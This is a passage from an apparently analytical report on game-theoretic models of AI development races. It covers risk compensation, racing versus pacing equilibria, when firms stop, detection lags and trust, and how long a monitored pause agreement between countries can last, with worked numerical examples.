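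A faster pace after a halt is not proof of competition, because labs that set their pace jointly would also speed up. Under Gan's common rule, the labs would raise their research share after the halt from 0.06 to about 0.3 percent, and the disaster probability would stay near 6 percent. They would finish at about the same date as without the halt, because without it they would have chosen to move more slowly.

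*Notes on risk compensation* shows that a lab with no rivals can more than cancel a safety gain by building a more capable system. In its model, the lab chooses a level of capability *C*, and outsiders provide an amount of safety work *W*. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*W*), and the lab gets *C* + *k* if it avoids one, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is *C* = *W* − *k*. With *k* at 1, doubling *W* from 2 to 4 leads the lab to triple *C* from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 percent.

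This happens because nothing in the model stops *C* from rising. If *C* could not exceed 1, the same doubling would raise the chance of survival to 78 percent. *Notes on risk compensation* gives flying as an example. Early aircraft had to become safer before many people would use them, so safety improvements probably increased the number of crashes. Now that airlines gain little from flying more recklessly, further safety work mostly reduces accidents.

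Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar limit in Trager and colleagues' model of competing AI companies. A safety breakthrough can lead companies to build more capable systems, to the point of cancelling the breakthrough's entire benefit. But the breakthrough always reduces risk if companies are already at a performance boundary, where further performance would cost too much. The 95 percent limit on research works the same way in Gan's race, provided the labs' compute did not grow during the halt.

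Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In the model of Trager and colleagues, total risk rises only if the contest function takes a particular form and the improvement works at every level of performance. The knowledge in the small race and in Gan's model does work at every level, because it reduces danger by the same proportion however fast or careless a lab is. Knowledge that made only slower or weaker systems safer would have a different effect, because a lab would lose more of its protection by rushing. For this reason, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version of a technology safe, so that states choose it over a more capable but riskier one.

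## Whether a delay can turn racing into mutual restraint

Competitors may each be willing to go slowly as long as the others do, and a delay might also bring them to a point where this mutual restraint can last. The one-shot race models cannot represent such an arrangement.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose speeds between 0, a pause, and 1, top speed, while the safety threshold advances at a constant speed *g* between the two. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, disaster strikes at a hazard λ, which may rise with the distance, and ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit is

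exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. A firm's profit therefore grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both advance equally, both profits grow at rate α − β.

The racing strategy is to develop at top speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand. Level firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

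With a constant hazard above the threshold, the main theorem reads as follows.

| Hazard λ | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a mutual race with mutual pacing for two level firms on the threshold. If both race, each goes faster by 1 − *g*, so each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. When λ is smaller than the extra growth, both firms prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing. Either firm can also secure at least the payoff of a mutual race by racing alone, because its own capability then determines the danger and its rival can never be further along than in a mutual race. So an arrangement to pace forever cannot hold when λ is this low.

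The upper cutoff concerns a leader at the threshold whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by slowing for a while, so racing regardless is no longer its best choice.

A firm loses more profit by slowing alone than by slowing with its rival, because a rival that also slows does it less damage. This creates the middle range, where a firm's best reply is to match its rival, whether the rival paces or races. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a mutual race from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

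### A one-off halt

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both strategies are equilibria. If one unit of time is five years, the hazard is 1 percent a month. Suppose also that the firms discount the future at 2 percent a month.

A one-off halt does not change either cutoff. Both strategies depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, so the halt affects later choices only if safety research continues and advances the threshold during the halt.

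Suppose it does, and that the two firms are level and so far above the threshold that the threshold would need 12 months to catch up. A new calculation from the paper's formulas gives 7.6 months as the longest that level firms following the pacing strategy will wait. In a 12-month wait they would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger for too long, so they race instead. If the race never stops and the hazard stays constant, disaster is certain eventually.

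Now an outside event halts both firms for six months. They accept the remaining six-month wait, so they extend the halt themselves and pace from then on. They spend 12 months above the threshold in total, and the probability of disaster is 11 percent instead of 100 percent. A four-month halt would leave an eight-month wait, and they would go back to racing.

The same halt does not change the behaviour of firms that follow the racing strategy, which resume at top speed. If safety research stops as well, neither kind of firm changes its behaviour, and the six months of waiting add a 6 percent chance of disaster.

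A lead makes restraint harder, and an equal halt does not shorten a lead. In this example, a firm that is ahead by four months of full-speed development will wait at most 3.8 months for the threshold, because the follower uses the wait to catch up. The six-month halt would therefore change what two level firms do, but not what these two do. If the lead is more than 8.9 months, no halt is long enough to produce restraint, because even at the threshold, where pacing is perfectly safe, the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

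These results assume that the firms already follow the pacing strategy, and the halt gives them no reason to adopt it. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead over a rival committed to racing. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing throughout. It loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. A common halt spares both firms the loss from slowing down first, but each faces the same choice again when the halt ends.

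An understanding reached during the halt could change what the firms expect of each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also studies a threat in which each firm paces until either one races, then races forever. The threat is credible while the hazard is below the upper cutoff. It can sustain pacing from the threshold if both firms prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race, which they do when the hazard is above the lower cutoff. The halt therefore affects the firms' opportunity to reach an understanding, but whether it can hold depends on the model's parameters.

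### A lasting slowdown

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1. To study a lasting slowdown, call it *v* and suppose that it remains above *g*. Racing instead of pacing then raises a firm's speed by *v* − *g*, so the cutoffs become

(*v* − *g*)(α − β) and (*v* − *g*)α

This extension was derived for this report and is not in the paper. Readers can check it by rescaling time so that the top speed is 1 again. This divides the safety speed, the hazard and the discount rate by *v*, and the original theorem then gives the two expressions above.

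A slower top speed reduces a firm's monthly gain from racing, while a system above the threshold remains as dangerous per month as before. The result depends on whether safety research also slows, as the next table shows for α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.6.

| Top speed *v* | Safety speed *g* | Cutoffs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Both |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.5 | Pacing only |
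| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 and 0.75 | Both |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 1 | Both |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.65 and 1.3 | Racing only |

If the slowdown spares safety research, racing stops being an equilibrium strategy once the top speed falls below 0.8. Level firms would also wait much longer for the threshold, up to 26 months at a top speed of 0.75 compared with 7.6 months at full speed, so the two firms that were 12 months above it would pause at once. If safety research slows as much as development, racing stops being an equilibrium strategy only once the top speed falls below 0.6. A chip shortage that hit safety research hardest could make pacing impossible.

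The result is weaker if the hazard starts from zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. A slower race then takes the firms less far above the threshold in a given time, so racing becomes less dangerous. With the paper's illustrative discount rate of 3 per unit of time, and α, β and *g* as before, racing at a top speed of 1 is an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That limit falls to 6.3 at a top speed of 0.75 and approaches 5 as the top speed approaches *g*. Slowing the firms from 1 to 0.75 therefore stops racing from being an equilibrium if the hazard rises by 6.4 per unit. If it rises by only 4, racing remains an equilibrium after any slowdown that leaves the top speed above *g*.

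The top speed also affects how much secrecy is possible before pacing breaks down. In the five-year example with constant hazard, pacing at full speed lasts only if the lag between developing a capability and deploying it is at most 18 months. If a halt left the lag longer than 18 months once development resumed, it would therefore break an arrangement that had worked before. At a top speed of 0.75, pacing can last with any lag, because the danger outweighs the benefit of even an undetected head start.

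"Pacing only" means just that racing regardless fails for a firm that is ahead, because that firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. When two firms are level, neither can do this, because the rival's system would determine the danger anyway. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that a mutual race from a level start remains a Nash equilibrium with a deployment lag of any length, even when the hazard is high.

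### When firms stop for good

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, models how far firms will develop a dangerous technology before stopping. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop permanently. In a later version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh justify making the stop permanent by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. The danger ends when both firms have stopped, and each keeps the profits from what it has built.

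Firms that observe each other perfectly never develop the technology past the point where going further would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too, so stopping first is safe. The firms may stop earlier, but at least one goes as far as a monopolist would.

In one of the paper's examples, profit grows with a firm's own technology at a constant rate α, and the two limits coincide. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches α. Suppose that α is 0.5, and that the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 per unit of technology, where a unit is a year's development. The firms then stop at

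ln(0.5/0.2)/0.4 = 2.3 units

and the probability of disaster on the way is 53 percent.

This rule does not depend on the calendar date. If an outside event halts both firms for a year, they resume, stop at 2.3 units a year later than they would have, and face the same 53 percent. Fudenberg and Koh interpret the hazard as a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses some unknown level. Under that interpretation, a lasting slowdown makes no difference either, because firms moving at half speed take twice as long to reach 2.3 units but cross the same levels on the way. The slowdown favoured restraint in the pacing model because danger in that model builds up with time spent above the threshold.

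If safety research during the halt halved the hazard at every level of technology, the firms would continue to 4 units before stopping, and the probability of disaster would rise to 63 percent. This is because they would stop at the same hazard as before but pass through more technology to reach it.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. Stopping then no longer removes the existing risk, so a firm compares its profit growth with

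λ′/(*r* + λ)

where *r* is the discount rate and λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with technology. In the example this ratio never exceeds 0.4, which is less than the profit growth of 0.5, so the firms never stop. A hazard that is high but no longer rising gives them no reason to, since they would have to live with it anyway. Firms that already face a great deal of danger have less of a future to protect.

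A temporary halt does not count as a stop in this model, because the firms can restart. If exits were also reversible, the limit on technology would no longer hold. The threat of resuming could then lead firms to stop earlier, but it could also keep them racing past that limit.

### Slow news and low trust

The limit depends on each firm knowing immediately when its rival has stopped. If firms find out late, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Each firm therefore prefers to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped, and the technology overshoots the limit. The expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average detection lag if detection is fast enough, but racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if detection is slow enough.

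Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical case in which both firms would want to stop immediately if they could trust each other to. With a year as the unit of time, the hazard is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. An endless race is an equilibrium if the average detection lag is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α) = 15 years

The limit is this long because the example is extremely dangerous, with disaster striking after an average of one year of racing. It therefore doesn't establish that ordinary detection would be good enough in less dangerous races. If the hazard were 0.6, the limit would be seven years.

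A halt could help here by giving inspectors time to set up monitoring that continues afterwards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with limits on research, which is harder to inspect than data centres. It builds on the facts that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, so monitoring those few people would presumably be less useful after a long halt. A lasting slowdown helps more directly, because a rival makes less progress in the time it takes to detect a violation.

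Doubts about the rival can do more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. In the same example with an average detection lag of two years, the outcome depends on the probability that each firm gives to its rival being rational. New calculations from the paper's formulas give these ranges:

| Probability that the rival is rational | Possible outcomes |
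|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms may still race forever, but with limited probability |

At a probability of 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent. A little trust is enough because stopping together is worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit, while an endless race is worth only 1.2 times that profit. The firms would need more trust if the danger were smaller or if stopping together were worth less.

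Faster detection does not always help when trust is low. If the probability that the rival is rational is 8 percent, the firms can agree to stop on the same date when the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 years. With a shorter lag, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmation, so the agreement fails. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about seven months. A halt that moderately improved monitoring could therefore leave such firms worse off than if monitoring had not improved.

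Firms also learn little about each other from a halt imposed from outside. A chip shortage stops reckless and careful firms alike, so a rival's inactivity during the shortage is no evidence of its intentions. Firms would learn more if the rival stayed idle after the shortage ended.

### How long an agreement can last

Governments could try to verify a pause by inspection instead of relying on trust. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If they race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27 percent. A paused country continues its safety research.

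The two pauses carry similar risks, but the leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months. A mutual pause can last longer, reducing the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes development, for instance because it can then defend everyone. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk is 79 percent with a 24-month mutual pause, compared with 99 percent in a race.

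Those figures also assume that both countries comply, so Gan adds a game in which each can secretly break the pause. Each gets 2.5 if both keep to it and 1 if both advance. If one country advances alone and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description of the AI race. The firms in the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* differ because they can see each other slow down and respond immediately.

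Suppose that inspectors discover a secret advance at a rate of *m* a month, and that the other country has *w* months in which a response would still restore its position. The cheat escapes with probability e^(−*mw*) and otherwise gets 1. Compliance is at least as good when

3.2e^(−*mw*) + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause, *w* is the follower's 12-month catch-up time, so inspectors need a discovery rate of 0.032 a month. This deters cheating although a cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time, because a failed attempt costs so much.

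Countries will also accept monitoring only if they lose no more from it than they gain from mutual restraint. In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 from restraint and loses 27*m* from monitoring at rate *m*, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 6.9 months. Growing compute shortens the window, which falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, any monitoring rate high enough to deter is higher than the countries will accept.

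A delay can therefore use up the time available for an agreement. If both countries halt for a year to negotiate while their compute keeps growing, an agreement signed at month 12 can last only about seven months. A chip shortage that froze both countries' compute would not use up that time. A cheat would still need at least 12 months to catch up, so the countries could negotiate for a year and have all 18.9 months left once growth resumed at its old rate. The shortage case is an inference from Gan's formulas, which do not include shortages.

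The date of 18.9 months is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries commit to equal safety research, the date moves to month 25.5, because keeping the agreement becomes more valuable. Closer rivals have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost.

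Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, without evidence about how governments value these outcomes. The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes development first. Cheating would therefore not give the follower a decisive advantage if only final victory mattered. As with racing and pacing, mutual advance remains an equilibrium even when an agreement is possible.

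In one version of the game, a delay makes a previously impossible agreement possible. The payoffs above assume milder risks than Gan's scenario, which puts the risk from racing at 80 percent. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement can then hold until month 10.4. A common halt of six or seven months would bring the countries to the start of that period, while a year-long halt with growing compute would take them past its end.
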